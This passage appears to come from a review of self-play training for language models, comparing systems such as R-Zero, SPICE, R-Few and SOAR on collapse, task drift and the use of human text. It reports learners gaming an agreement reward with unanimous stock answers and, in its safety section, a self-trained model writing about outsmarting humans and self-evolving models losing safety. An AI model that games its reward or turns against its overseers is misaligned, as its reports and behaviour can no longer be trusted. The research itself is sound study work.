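The learner improved with the gate on, even when neither reward used a program's real output. All four coding runs collapsed when the gate was off, including the one in which both rewards used real output. Pu and colleagues found the same difference when they tested the learners on finding inputs and writing programs.

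The learner could collapse even while training on real outputs. Without the gate, the generator drifted toward programs whose output changes from run to run, such as one that prints a set of words in whatever order Python stores them. The real output is then only one of many possible outputs, and the learner can't predict which one the checker will compare its answer with, so its reward becomes mostly noise.

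Results from the artificial language support this explanation. Learners rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting score without a gate, while those rewarded for agreement got worse. The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Luck could explain part of the 7 to 10 point gains with the gate on, but not the fall from 53% to 18%.

### Why agreement rewards favour ambiguous problems

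Agreement can be a good stand-in for correctness. Suppose that 40% of a learner's attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest make unrelated mistakes. A right answer then agrees with about 7 of the 16 attempts, counting itself, and scores 0.44, while a mistake that occurs only once scores 0.06. Training therefore makes the right answer more common, which helps explain how the gated learners improved without being scored on a program's real output.

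An ambiguous problem has no right answer, but if all 16 attempts give the same stock reply, such as "0", each still earns the full reward of 1. Repeating a stock reply takes less skill than tracing a complicated program correctly 16 times. Pu and colleagues found that once the learner has settled on stock replies, corrupted problems earn higher rewards than clean ones. The reward therefore can't be relied on to reduce the influence of bad data.

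The habit can then spread to clean problems, where a unanimous wrong answer also earns a reward of 1. In the coding runs without a gate, the attempts nearly always matched one another and were nearly always wrong within about 200 updates, with a gap of almost 100 percentage points between agreement and accuracy. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so the learner stops changing.

Collapse came faster when the generator's pass rate used real outputs. Pu and colleagues argue that such a generator writes cleaner programs, on which the learner can reach false agreement more easily. This explanation is still a conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with their finding that ambiguous programs are the easiest to agree on.

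### How strict the gate has to be

Pu and colleagues next let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the gate, in runs where neither reward used real outputs. When no rejected programs got through, the learner's agreement exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points in training. Letting 5% through raised this gap to 44 points but barely lowered the coding score, from 67.4% to 66.8%. The score was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but fell to 0.4% when 40% did.

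The collapse barely showed in a broader test, because that test also included easier problems and other kinds of task. The average score on it started at 31.3% and rose to 61.9% without a leak. With a leak of 40% it was 32.9%, and it fell below its starting level only with a leak of 70%. Anyone who looked only at this average would have concluded that a leak of 40% kept the learner from improving but did no other harm.

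In a further run, the gate stayed strict for 150 updates and then began to admit 5% of failed programs. By update 450 the score was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% without the leak. Surprisingly, the same leak had done almost no damage when it was present from the beginning. Either a late leak is more harmful than an early one, or results vary a good deal from run to run. If they vary that much, the exact threshold between 20% and 40% is unreliable, although the difference between a strict gate and no gate is far too large to be chance.

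For the proposal to return to human text, this is the most serious counterexample so far. A filter that runs each program twice kept self-play stable for hundreds of updates, and no human text entered the training. Every run also had a KL penalty, with β = 0.01, and a learner pretrained on human text. Neither of these prevented collapse when the gate was off. Pu and colleagues did not try a gate without the penalty, so they can't say how much it contributed to the stable runs.

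But all their tests score programs and outputs. The learner could have begun to reason in a private shorthand, or lost its ability to write a letter, and the scores would be the same. The gate also requires something a computer can run, and it has no equivalent for essays or advice. *G-Zero* (2026) already extends self-play to open-ended writing without a checker.

A strict gate also left the generator short of new problems. The learner improved quickly for about 160 updates, more slowly up to about 440 as it trained again on stored problems, and then stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the training set. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding outside tasks, which is close to interleaving but is meant mainly to supply new problems rather than to prevent collapse. They didn't test the idea, but *Guided Self-Evolving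 LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the paper that introduced R-Few, does something similar with human-written examples.

### Questions that become too alike

A gate that rejects faulty questions does not ensure that the remaining ones cover a range of topics. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured this range by sorting questions into 128 clusters of mathematical topics. It used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Before R-Zero training, Qwen3-4B wrote questions in 89 of the clusters. After training, its questions covered only 65, and the ten largest clusters held 79.5% of them, up from 61.2%.

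One cluster contained 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all asked for the smallest whole number *n* that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with small changes to the polynomials. This is the kind of task drift that Wei and colleagues described with long multiplication.

R-Zero's penalty for repetition is too weak to stop this. It compares the wording of questions within one batch and subtracts from each question's reward the share of the batch that is worded similarly. If 20 questions in a batch of 100 are near copies, each loses only 0.2, and one with a pass rate of 50% still scores 0.8. The penalty doesn't count earlier batches, so the generator can reuse the same template indefinitely.

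R-Zero's questions therefore narrowed, as the bell curve did when only its central samples were kept. The reward for difficulty evidently doesn't force a generator to explore, because the generator can earn it with sufficiently difficult questions of a familiar kind.

Mishra's remedy, called Prism, keeps a running count of the questions in each cluster and pays more for rare ones. The generator's reward is

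*g*(*p*) × (1 + 5 exp(−*n*/*n̄*)),

where *n* is the count for the question's cluster and *n̄* is the average count. The factor *g*(*p*) depends on difficulty, with a peak at *p* = 0.75 and a value of zero below 0.5 or above 0.9. A question in an empty cluster earns six times the basic reward, one in an average cluster 2.8 times, and one in a cluster with five times the average count almost exactly the basic reward. Since the terms are multiplied, an impossible question earns nothing however rare its topic is.

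With this reward, the questions covered 107 clusters, and the ten largest clusters contained 42.4% of the questions. The learner also scored higher than R-Zero's learner on all seven mathematics benchmarks. The difference was 4.0 points on problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and 1.4 points on a standard set of 500 problems.

The improvement in coverage is clearer than the improvement in scores. Mishra tried four bonus strengths on the set of 500 problems, and the weakest and strongest both did worse than R-Zero. A difference of 1.4 points on that set is seven problems. Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero under identical conditions, but all seven R-Zero scores exactly match those Huang and colleagues published, while several of the untrained model's scores differ between the two papers. The comparison may therefore mix results from two set-ups.

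Prism also uses human data. Mishra built the map from about 12,500 human-written competition problems, and its clusters stay fixed during training. The learner doesn't train on those problems, but they anchor the generated tasks by determining which topics count as neglected. This can keep a generator from abandoning geometry, but it can't reward a kind of mathematics that the 12,500 problems lack, and it doesn't help maintain the learner's English.

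Two related papers identify the same problem. According to Mishra, the paper on the R-Diverse system introduced the term "diversity illusion" for questions that vary on the surface but repeat the same content. Wei Liu and colleagues (2026) state their thesis in their title, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. A pass rate doesn't measure this gain. For example, the learner might fail half of the polynomial questions through arithmetic slips even though it has nothing left to learn about divisibility.

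### Practising for one human-written problem

Another way to limit task drift is to give the generator a target. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single hard, human-written programming problem. With this problem in its prompt, the generator writes easier ones that should help the learner solve it. The learner practises on those and then attempts the original.

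One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers from the list that includes it. The generator first produced a problem about finding the largest number that divides at least *K* members of the list, then one about counting how many members each divisor divides, and then one that combined the two ideas.

The generator's reward has the same form as R-Zero's, but *p* is calculated by running tests instead of taking a vote. The generator writes a reference program for each practice problem, and running that program produces the correct answers. A filter rejects programs that crash, take too long or always print the same output. Yoshiyama and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the learner received no feedback on the target problem.

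One experiment tested Qwen3-8B on 28 problems that it solved less than 70% of the time, but at least once in 512 attempts. Before training, it succeeded on about 27% of attempts on average. Without a checker to pick out good answers, training raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, and most of the improvement came within the first ten updates. The method also worked on some problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, which a majority vote cannot correct.

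Practice made almost no difference, though, on the nine problems that the model had solved in at most 10% of attempts. This fits the suspicion that self-play mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. If so, even a system that never collapses would still need human text to supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Yoshiyama and colleagues also measured drift from the target. The wording of the practice problems became more similar to it early in training and then less similar, while the reference programs became more varied. This could be task drift, or the generator could have moved on to component skills. The learner's success on the target stayed roughly level meanwhile, so the change did no visible harm within the 50 updates of a run.

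Unlike the other systems, this design deals with language drift by freezing the original model's weights and training only two small sets of added weights, one for each role. Removing the added weights restores the original model exactly, including its English, but also removes the gain, so each new problem needs its own training. That is reasonable for one valuable problem but not for building a generally better model.

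### Loss of safety

Training on generated problems may also change how a model treats people. Zhao and colleagues' Llama-based model wrote a passage about outsmarting machines and humans, which they called an "uh-oh moment". They saw several similar passages and concluded that systems trained this way still need oversight. But they didn't count the passages or compare them with the original model's output, so the passages don't show that self-play made the model more hostile.

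*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured safety in models that change themselves, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model trained with Absolute Zero. That model became less safe and ended with a safe rate (how often it behaved safely) of 63.5%. The researchers examined the problems and solutions it had written for itself and concluded that harmful content in them was probably not the cause.

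They then replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and the safe rate fell further, to 52.25%. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning disturbs old abilities more than reinforcement learning does. It also fits earlier work cited in the paper, which showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's trained safety behaviour. Harmless programming exercises can apparently have the same effect when the model writes them itself.

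Neither a data gate nor a broader range of topics would prevent this, because the exercises themselves were not the problem. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that loops such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero can accumulate errors and misdirect training over long runs, and proposes using a separate language model to inspect the process during training. Ordinary human documents may not help much either, since they contain plenty of unsafe advice. Replaying examples of people's requests with safe responses would address the loss more directly.

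## Experiments that bring human text into the problem-setting loop

A generator can work from human-written material instead of relying only on what the model has already learned. In SPICE (Meta, October 2025), the generator reads web documents and writes questions about them. R-Few (Tencent, December 2025) gives its generator a few human-written questions and also trains the learner on such questions. R-Few is the closest match to the proposal so far, but its human data is question-answer pairs rather than ordinary prose.

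### Questions from documents

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, trained one model in both roles. A round of training works like this:

1. The software picks a passage at random from 20,000 web documents, half of them mathematical and half general.
2. The generator reads the passage and writes a question with a reference answer taken from it.
3. The learner attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage.
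4. Each attempt that matches the reference answer scores 1, and the others score 0.
5. The generator earns more the more evenly the attempts split between right and wrong.
6. Training updates the shared weights using both sets of scores.

Only the generator sees the passage, so it has information that the learner lacks, even though both are the same network. Under Li and colleagues' information argument, the passage is an outside signal, and it can contain facts that the model never learned.

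The generator's reward depends on the variance of the eight scores. With pass rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25, and the reward is

exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

SPICE's reward for the generator is about 0.37 at a pass rate of 1/8, 0.82 at 1/4 and 1 at 1/2. R-Zero's reward at 1/4 is only 0.5, so SPICE's generator loses less reward when its questions are slightly too hard. A question that the learner never answers correctly still earns about 0.04, while a malformed one earns −0.1.

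One passage about the scale of the solar system shows how the questions changed. It includes the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50 of training, the generator produced a question about the diameter of the Moon, which is in the passage. At step 480, it produced a question about an alien moon of the same diameter, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The task was to find the distance from the planet to the star. Two objects look the same size when their distances are in proportion to their diameters, so the answer is 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, or about 149.7 million km. The closest of the four options was 149.6 million km, the Earth-Sun distance in the passage.

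An early version of the learner guessed that stars are about 1,000 times as far away as moons and chose the wrong option. A later version set up the ratio and chose the right option, though the result of its division was off by 863 km.

The passage shows that 149.6 million km is a real distance, but only the model has checked that it is the answer to the question. If the generator had got the geometry wrong, it would have paired a real distance with a question that has a different answer. Documents are therefore a weaker check than running code or verifying a formal proof.

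### How much the documents add

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.8 on 11 benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning before training, 39.5 after training with R-Zero, and 44.9 after training with SPICE. When a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions from documents instead, the learner reached 43.0, so a small generator that kept training did better than a much larger fixed one.

The comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the documents, because the two systems also differ in their rewards and in where the answers come from. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a version of SPICE without documents, which scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 for the version with them. Self-play alone accounted for 4.9 points of the improvement and the documents for another 3.2, so about 60% of the gain needed no human text beyond pretraining.

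Liu and colleagues checked that both roles kept improving by freezing the model at step 200 and testing later versions against it. Later generators wrote harder questions, which lowered the frozen learner's pass rate from 55% to 35%. Later learners got better at answering the frozen generator's questions, raising the pass rate from 55% to 85%.

Some of the SPICE results need caution. On OctoThinker-8B, another of the four base models, seven of SPICE's 11 scores match the best score among the comparison methods to the decimal place, which is unlikely in separate training runs. In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) reran SPICE with their own prompts and documents. On nine benchmarks, their version beat R-Zero by 50.2 to 48.2 with Qwen3-4B, but only by 53.9 to 53.7 with Qwen3-8B. The documents may matter less for a larger model, or the benefit may depend on details of the prompts.

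SPICE also does little to keep the learner's language close to human language. Unlike pretraining, it doesn't train the model to predict the sentences in the documents, and Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty. The generator shares the learner's weights and has to understand human prose to write questions about it, so training the generator might indirectly protect the learner's reading ability.

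### Human questions for both the generator and the learner

The human data in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* comes from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. R-Few uses a random 1% of it (about 2,300 questions) or 5% (about 11,600).

The software includes zero to five of the human questions in the generator's prompt each time it writes a question. With none, the generator works as it does in R-Zero, which leaves it some freedom to explore. The difficulty reward also comes from R-Zero. The paper describes a bonus for resembling the human questions, but its printed reward formula doesn't include one.

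The learner then attempts each question from both sources eight times. A filter keeps questions with a pass rate between 30% and 70%, so the number of human questions in a batch depends on how many are at the right difficulty for the learner at that moment. A correct answer to a human question earns extra weight.

Training alternates five generator updates with ten learner updates, for ten cycles. The learner's training set contains both human and generated questions throughout, so R-Few tests mixing the two kinds of data rather than interleaving them.

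The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks. They leave out two difficult mathematics contests that lower the averages in the SPICE paper, so the two sets of averages aren't comparable.

| Training | Human-made questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

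General-Reasoner was trained on the full set of human questions. With Qwen3-8B, R-Few did slightly better than General-Reasoner using a twentieth of those questions. The lead comes from one benchmark, the AMC contest problems, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Over the other eight benchmarks, General-Reasoner was ahead by 0.1 points. With Qwen3-4B, General-Reasoner was ahead by 3.6 points overall, so generated questions were a poorer substitute for human ones in the smaller model.

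### Which use of the human questions helped

R-Few may work because the generator imitates human questions, or because the learner practises on questions with reliable answers. The paper's experiments can't tell these explanations apart. They remove three other parts of the system, one at a time, from the 5% version with Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
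| Without difficulty filter | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| Without the generator's warm-up | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| Without training the generator | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| R-Zero | 67.6 | 36.3 |

The warm-up is a short round of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the generator to follow the required format when its prompt is long. In mathematics, R-Few scores 3.4 points higher than R-Zero, and removing either the filter or the warm-up lowers its score by 1.9 points. Some of the improvement that seems to come from the human data may therefore come from the filter and the warm-up.

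A proper test would need four runs with the same filter and warm-up, giving human questions to neither role, to the generator only, to the learner only, and to both. If the learner-only run did as well as the run with both, a developer could leave the generator alone and add human questions to the learner's batches. This could happen because the majority votes that R-Zero uses as answers became less accurate during training, whereas the answers to human questions don't change.

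### Signs of drift in the questions

R-Few's developers also tracked the length of the generated questions and their diversity, measured by the variety of two-word sequences. Under R-Zero, this diversity measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then rose again. But the questions also became much longer during the rise, and longer questions naturally contain more different word pairs. Under R-Few, both diversity and length stayed stable.

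Questions became harder under both systems, judged by how often the original Qwen3-8B got them wrong. The developers argue that R-Zero's questions were harder mainly because they were longer. If they are right, the reward for difficulty pushed R-Zero's generator toward padding, and the human examples in the other system prevented this.

These curves are the closest either paper comes to measuring language drift, and they describe only the generator's questions. Neither SPICE nor R-Few measures the learner's fluency or its loss on human text. The later of the learner's two solutions to the Moon problem is longer, has a heading for each step, and is in plain English that is easy to follow, but a single solution can't establish a trend.

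### Setting the difficulty in advance

Fan and colleagues argue that systems like R-Zero are unstable because the learner's ability changes while the generator is adapting to it. In their simplified model, a learner with ability 0 passes questions of difficulty 0.5 at a rate of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. A generator targeting a 50% pass rate will therefore start to write easier questions. But if the learner's ability meanwhile rises to 1, its pass rate on the old questions becomes 62%, and the generator should have written harder ones. When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the fourth generator's questions were easier than the third's for every version of the learner.

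The DARC system trains the generator first and the learner afterwards. The generator receives a document and a target pass rate of 80%, 50% or 20%. A frozen model attempts its questions, so difficulty is always measured against the same model. The generator loses its reward if another model judges that the question has nothing to do with the document. Once trained, the generator writes the whole set of questions, and the learner works through them from easy to hard. A copy of the learner that can see the document votes on the answers.

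DARC averaged 56.3 with Qwen3-8B on the same nine benchmarks, ahead of the version of R-Few that used 1% of the human questions. Yet the documents improved the answers only a little. Among questions where having the document changed how well Qwen3-4B did, the document helped in 50.9% of cases. For documents longer than about 5,000 tokens, it helped in only 39.2%.

Fan and colleagues also trained the original models on the same documents by ordinary next-token prediction, with no generated questions at all:

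| Training | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 27.9 | 63.3 | 33.1 |
| Next-token prediction on documents | 62.9 | 31.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| R-Zero | 61.1 | 32.2 | 67.6 | 36.3 |
| DARC | 66.7 | 34.1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |

This run shows, as intended, that DARC does more than memorise its documents. It is also the closest these experiments come to the proposal's human block, and for Qwen3-4B it worked about as well as R-Zero. So if reasoning scores improve after a developer adds blocks of documents to self-play, the model may have learned something new from the documents rather than recovered from damage.

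The comparison treats documents and generated questions as alternatives, so it doesn't show what happens when a learner alternates between them. DARC's questions did still raise the scores of a model already trained on 12,000 human-made mathematics problems, by 1.2 points in both mathematics and general reasoning.

### Paying the generator for progress on human problems

Human problems can also serve as a test that the generator never sees. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, selected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. A model learns almost nothing from such problems through ordinary reinforcement learning.

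Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of the model, a generator and a learner. The generator writes sets of 64 questions with answers. For each set, four copies of the learner train on it for ten updates and then attempt a sample of the hard human problems. The generator's reward is the average improvement in their accuracy. If accuracy doesn't change, the reward is zero, even if the questions were suitably difficult. Once the average reward exceeds one percentage point, an improved copy of the learner becomes the new starting point.

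The researchers then trained fresh learners on the hard problems together with various sets of easier questions. The table shows the share of unseen hard problems that the learners solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

| Added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Questions from a generator rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
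| SOAR's questions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| All 6,750 MATH training questions | 22.0% | 16.2% |

SOAR's questions did better on average than those from a generator rewarded for difficulty, although results varied a good deal between runs. On MATH, even 128 human-written questions did better than SOAR's. A developer with suitable human questions therefore has little reason to generate substitutes, so SOAR is most useful where no such questions exist.

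The choice of reward also affected variety. Sundaram and colleagues estimated the number of distinct ideas in sets of 128 questions from each generator. The estimate was about 35 for the untrained generator, between 32 and 35 for SOAR's generators, and 11 for the generator rewarded for difficulty. Human problems therefore kept the curriculum varied without appearing in any prompt.

Only about a third of SOAR's questions came with a correct answer, compared with 55% of those from the generator rewarded for difficulty. In a short warm-up, varied questions seem to matter more than correct answers. This is consistent with Pu and colleagues' finding that bad problems can ruin a long training run, because SOAR's learners trained on few generated questions and also practised on human problems with reliable answers.

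The method takes a lot of compute because calculating each reward requires training several learners. One run with this 3-billion-parameter model took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end processors.

The Self-play Theorem Prover (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts from human mathematics. Its generator receives a known theorem and is trained to write a related conjecture that the learner can prove, but only rarely. A formal verifier checks the proofs. Because the conjectures and proofs are in a formal language, the known theorems can limit task drift but don't help maintain the learner's English.

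### Human questions, generated questions or both

*TTCS* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the test questions, without their answers, as its human text. A generator writes variants of these questions, and the learner trains on both the originals and the variants, using the majority vote among its own answers as pseudo-labels. The developers sample the originals repeatedly because they fear that letting generated questions dominate the batches could cause model collapse.

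They compared the method with R-Zero, which trains only on generated questions, and with TTRL, an earlier method that trains only on the test questions. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Questions in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 26.0 | 34.6 |
| Generated only (R-Zero) | 31.7 | 42.1 | 40.0 |
| Human only (TTRL) | 36.6 | 48.4 | 43.6 |
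| Both (TTCS) | 41.5 | 52.5 | 47.2 |

Every model did best when trained on both human and generated questions. The comparison with R-Zero is uneven because TTRL and TTCS trained models on the same questions used to score them. Both had this advantage, so the gap of about four points between them is better evidence that generated variants help when added to human questions. Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. After training on one standard set of 500 problems, the smallest model's score on AIME 2024, a harder contest, rose from 7.1 to 12.9.

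A few human questions can be enough to start with. Yang and colleagues also gave the smallest model only three of the 30 questions from AIME 2024. Its score on the contest rose from 7.1 to 13.3, about half of the improvement it made with all 30. In R-Few, the first 2,300 human questions raised Qwen3-8B's average by 1.4 points over R-Zero, and another 9,300 added 1.6 more. Both experiments vary the amount of human data, but that data consists of questions much like those in the test, so they provide little evidence about how much ordinary prose a learner would need to keep its English.

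### Separate blocks or a mixture

Sundaram and colleagues compared two schedules for combining easier questions with the hard human problems. In one, the learner trained on the easier questions for 64 steps and then only on the hard problems. In the other, it trained on both throughout.

On MATH, with questions from an untrained generator, separate blocks worked better than mixing. On HARP and a third collection, OlympiadBench, performance with separate blocks jumped early and then crashed, while mixing was more stable and ended higher. The easier block in these two comparisons used human-written questions, so a switch from generated to human data can't have caused the crash. The crash followed a sudden switch from easy problems to very hard ones.

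These results don't favour one schedule in general. Li and Zou's theorem supports finishing with real data, which fits the result on MATH but not the other two. A block of very hard problems differs from the proposal's block of human text, because a learner can learn from documents even when it can't solve any of the problems. Sundaram and colleagues also switched only once, so they didn't test the repeated alternation that Lowe and colleagues used in communication games.

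### Do human examples narrow the curriculum?

Human examples could limit a generator to familiar topics and keep it from finding useful problems that people haven't thought of. In early experiments, Sundaram and colleagues put sample questions in the generator's prompt, but it often just copied them, so they switched to a prompt that names only subjects.

TTCS penalises copying, but its examples show how hard it is to write a good variant. One human question asks for a product involving a 13th root of unity, a number that gives 1 when raised to the 13th power. At the tenth iteration, the generator kept the opening of the question but asked for the sum of that number's powers from 0 to 12. This sum is always zero, so the variant looks like the original but requires only a standard fact. By the 15th iteration, the generated question no longer involved roots of unity and instead asked how many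 ways three squares can add up to 2025.

Human data also influences what the learner gets better at. In an R-Few experiment, models trained on human questions from one subject at a time were tested on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Questions from a subject usually helped most with that subject. Mathematics questions helped most widely, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. This doesn't prove that the examples narrowed the generator's questions, because the learner also trained directly on the human questions.

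SPICE provides a cleaner test, since its learner never sees the documents. These are the results for Qwen3-4B with different collections:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The documents the generator read clearly affected the problems it set. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the collections works best overall, and they list an average of 43.2 for mathematical documents alone. But the 11 scores they print for that version average 45.0, about the same as the 44.9 for both collections. The broader collection improved general reasoning but made mathematics somewhat worse.

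Steering isn't necessarily a fault, since R-Few's developers present it as a way to control what a self-training model learns, and a developer worried about task drift would want that control. A generator without human examples can still produce a narrow range of problems. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that, without outside correction, a generator tends to produce tidy, familiar tasks that resemble its pretraining data and to neglect rare ones such as subtle metaphors. R-Zero's hundreds of near-identical questions about polynomials came from a generator with no human examples.

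A system can also keep its questions varied without human data. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes one that compares new questions with those from earlier rounds and takes account of the skills they require. It kept improving for five rounds, about two more than R-Zero usually did. The objection is therefore strongest against a small or one-sided set of examples in the generator's prompt. SOAR avoids that problem by using human problems only to score progress, but its generator still isn't rewarded for teaching anything those problems don't test.

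## Fine-tuning experiments with hard examples and replayed text

Self-play systems change the problems, the answers and the learner at the same time, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the hard problems or the human data. Fine-tuning experiments are simpler because the new data stay fixed. Some test whether training on hard examples lowers a model's performance on ordinary ones, and others measure how much old text a model must train on again to keep its old abilities.

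### Examples written to fool a model

Before researchers used generators to produce problems that language models get wrong, people wrote them. In Adversarial NLI, a dataset that Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020, models classify whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, contributors wrote statements that fooled the current model, and the researchers trained a stronger model between rounds. Adding these examples to the usual training data raised accuracy on the hard test questions from about a third to just over half. Accuracy on two ordinary test sets stayed above 90%.

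Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write reading-comprehension questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources. Eric Wallace and colleagues (2022) collected adversarial examples over 20 rounds, using a small set of passages. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. The results may differ because a single round concentrates on the faults of one model, while 20 rounds cover many more.

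In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) had a generator model write the attacks. It learned from human-written examples that had fooled a classifier, and recombined them. For example, it combined a statement about the population of Nassau County with one about a resort called Crystal Mountain to produce a false claim about the population of Crystal Mountain. The generator was no better at the task than the classifier, so the improvement couldn't come from a stronger model's knowledge.

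| Test | Trained on human attacks | Trained on human and imitated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, same round | 44.1% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial NLI, next round | 32.5% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round after that | 29.4% | 40.2% |
| Hate speech, same round | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hate speech, later round | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The hate-speech scores are AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one. Synthetic attacks from methods that did not learn from the human examples made the classifiers less robust. An attack's success rate against the classifier also did not predict whether training on it would help. This is a problem for a generator rewarded only for the learner's failure rate, but imitating as few as 500 human attacks was enough to remedy it.

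These scores all come from attacks. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) is a better test of ordinary performance. In it, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character is injured. They then added three kinds of hard example: attacks written by people, GPT-3 paraphrases of those attacks, and attacks written by people with a tool that suggested word changes. After this training, contractors took 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a new failure with the tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it.

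Adversarial training did not make the classifier worse at its ordinary task. The classifier wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless continuations before the training and 24.5% after. Human raters found the accepted continuations about as good as unfiltered ones both before and after, though the researchers had set each classifier's threshold to achieve this. The classifier missed two injuries out of 2,447 each time, too few misses to detect a change.

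Hard examples made up only 11% of the training set. The other 89% was ordinary story text, so the experiment is closer to a test of mixing the two than of training on hard examples alone.

A newer experiment selects hard examples from existing text. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on recent changes to Wikipedia, drawing up to 20% of each batch from older articles. They always chose the passages with the highest perplexity in one run and chose at random in another. Choosing the hardest passages did not worsen the model's recall of the old articles, since it answered 27.4% of questions about them correctly, against 25.2% with random selection. It also had the highest score of any version on new facts, at 38.8%.

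Both runs scored far below the original model, which got 54.3% of the old questions right. Without any old text, the score fell to 11.7%. Guessing would score 25% if the questions had four options, as in the benchmark they imitate, so part of this fall may be a failure to answer in the required format rather than lost knowledge.

### The pretraining term in InstructGPT

A model may need to replay only a small amount of its earlier data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains that learning something new usually takes more effort than keeping it.

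OpenAI combined replay with reinforcement learning in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. The company first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by people. It then trained a reward model to predict which of several responses people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted preference. The full version maximises

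E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))] + γ E[ln π(*z*)].

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the learner's response and *r* is the reward. π is the probability the learner assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the learner made before reinforcement learning. The term with β is the KL penalty. The last term is the negative of the pretraining loss on *z*, a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets its weight. The reward and the pretraining text influence training together, so this is mixing rather than interleaving.

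Without the pretraining term (γ = 0), the model's scores fell on several public benchmarks. Adding the term reduced these drops on every dataset and raised the model's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending. The model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. The term did not greatly change how much people liked the responses.

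The requests in this experiment came from people, more than 96% of them were in English, and the reward came from human preferences. Reinforcement learning damaged old abilities even under these conditions, which supports premise 2 of the argument. However, the evidence is a fall in benchmark scores, which doesn't establish that the model's vocabulary or grammar deteriorated.

### How far one per cent goes

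In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much pretraining text to mix into fine-tuning to limit forgetting. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 other kinds of text, including emails, code and legal documents. Over 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text in the mix from 0% to 5%. They measured forgetting by the loss on unseen pretraining text at the point in each run where the model best predicted the new kind of text.

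That loss closely followed the formula

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^α + *E*.

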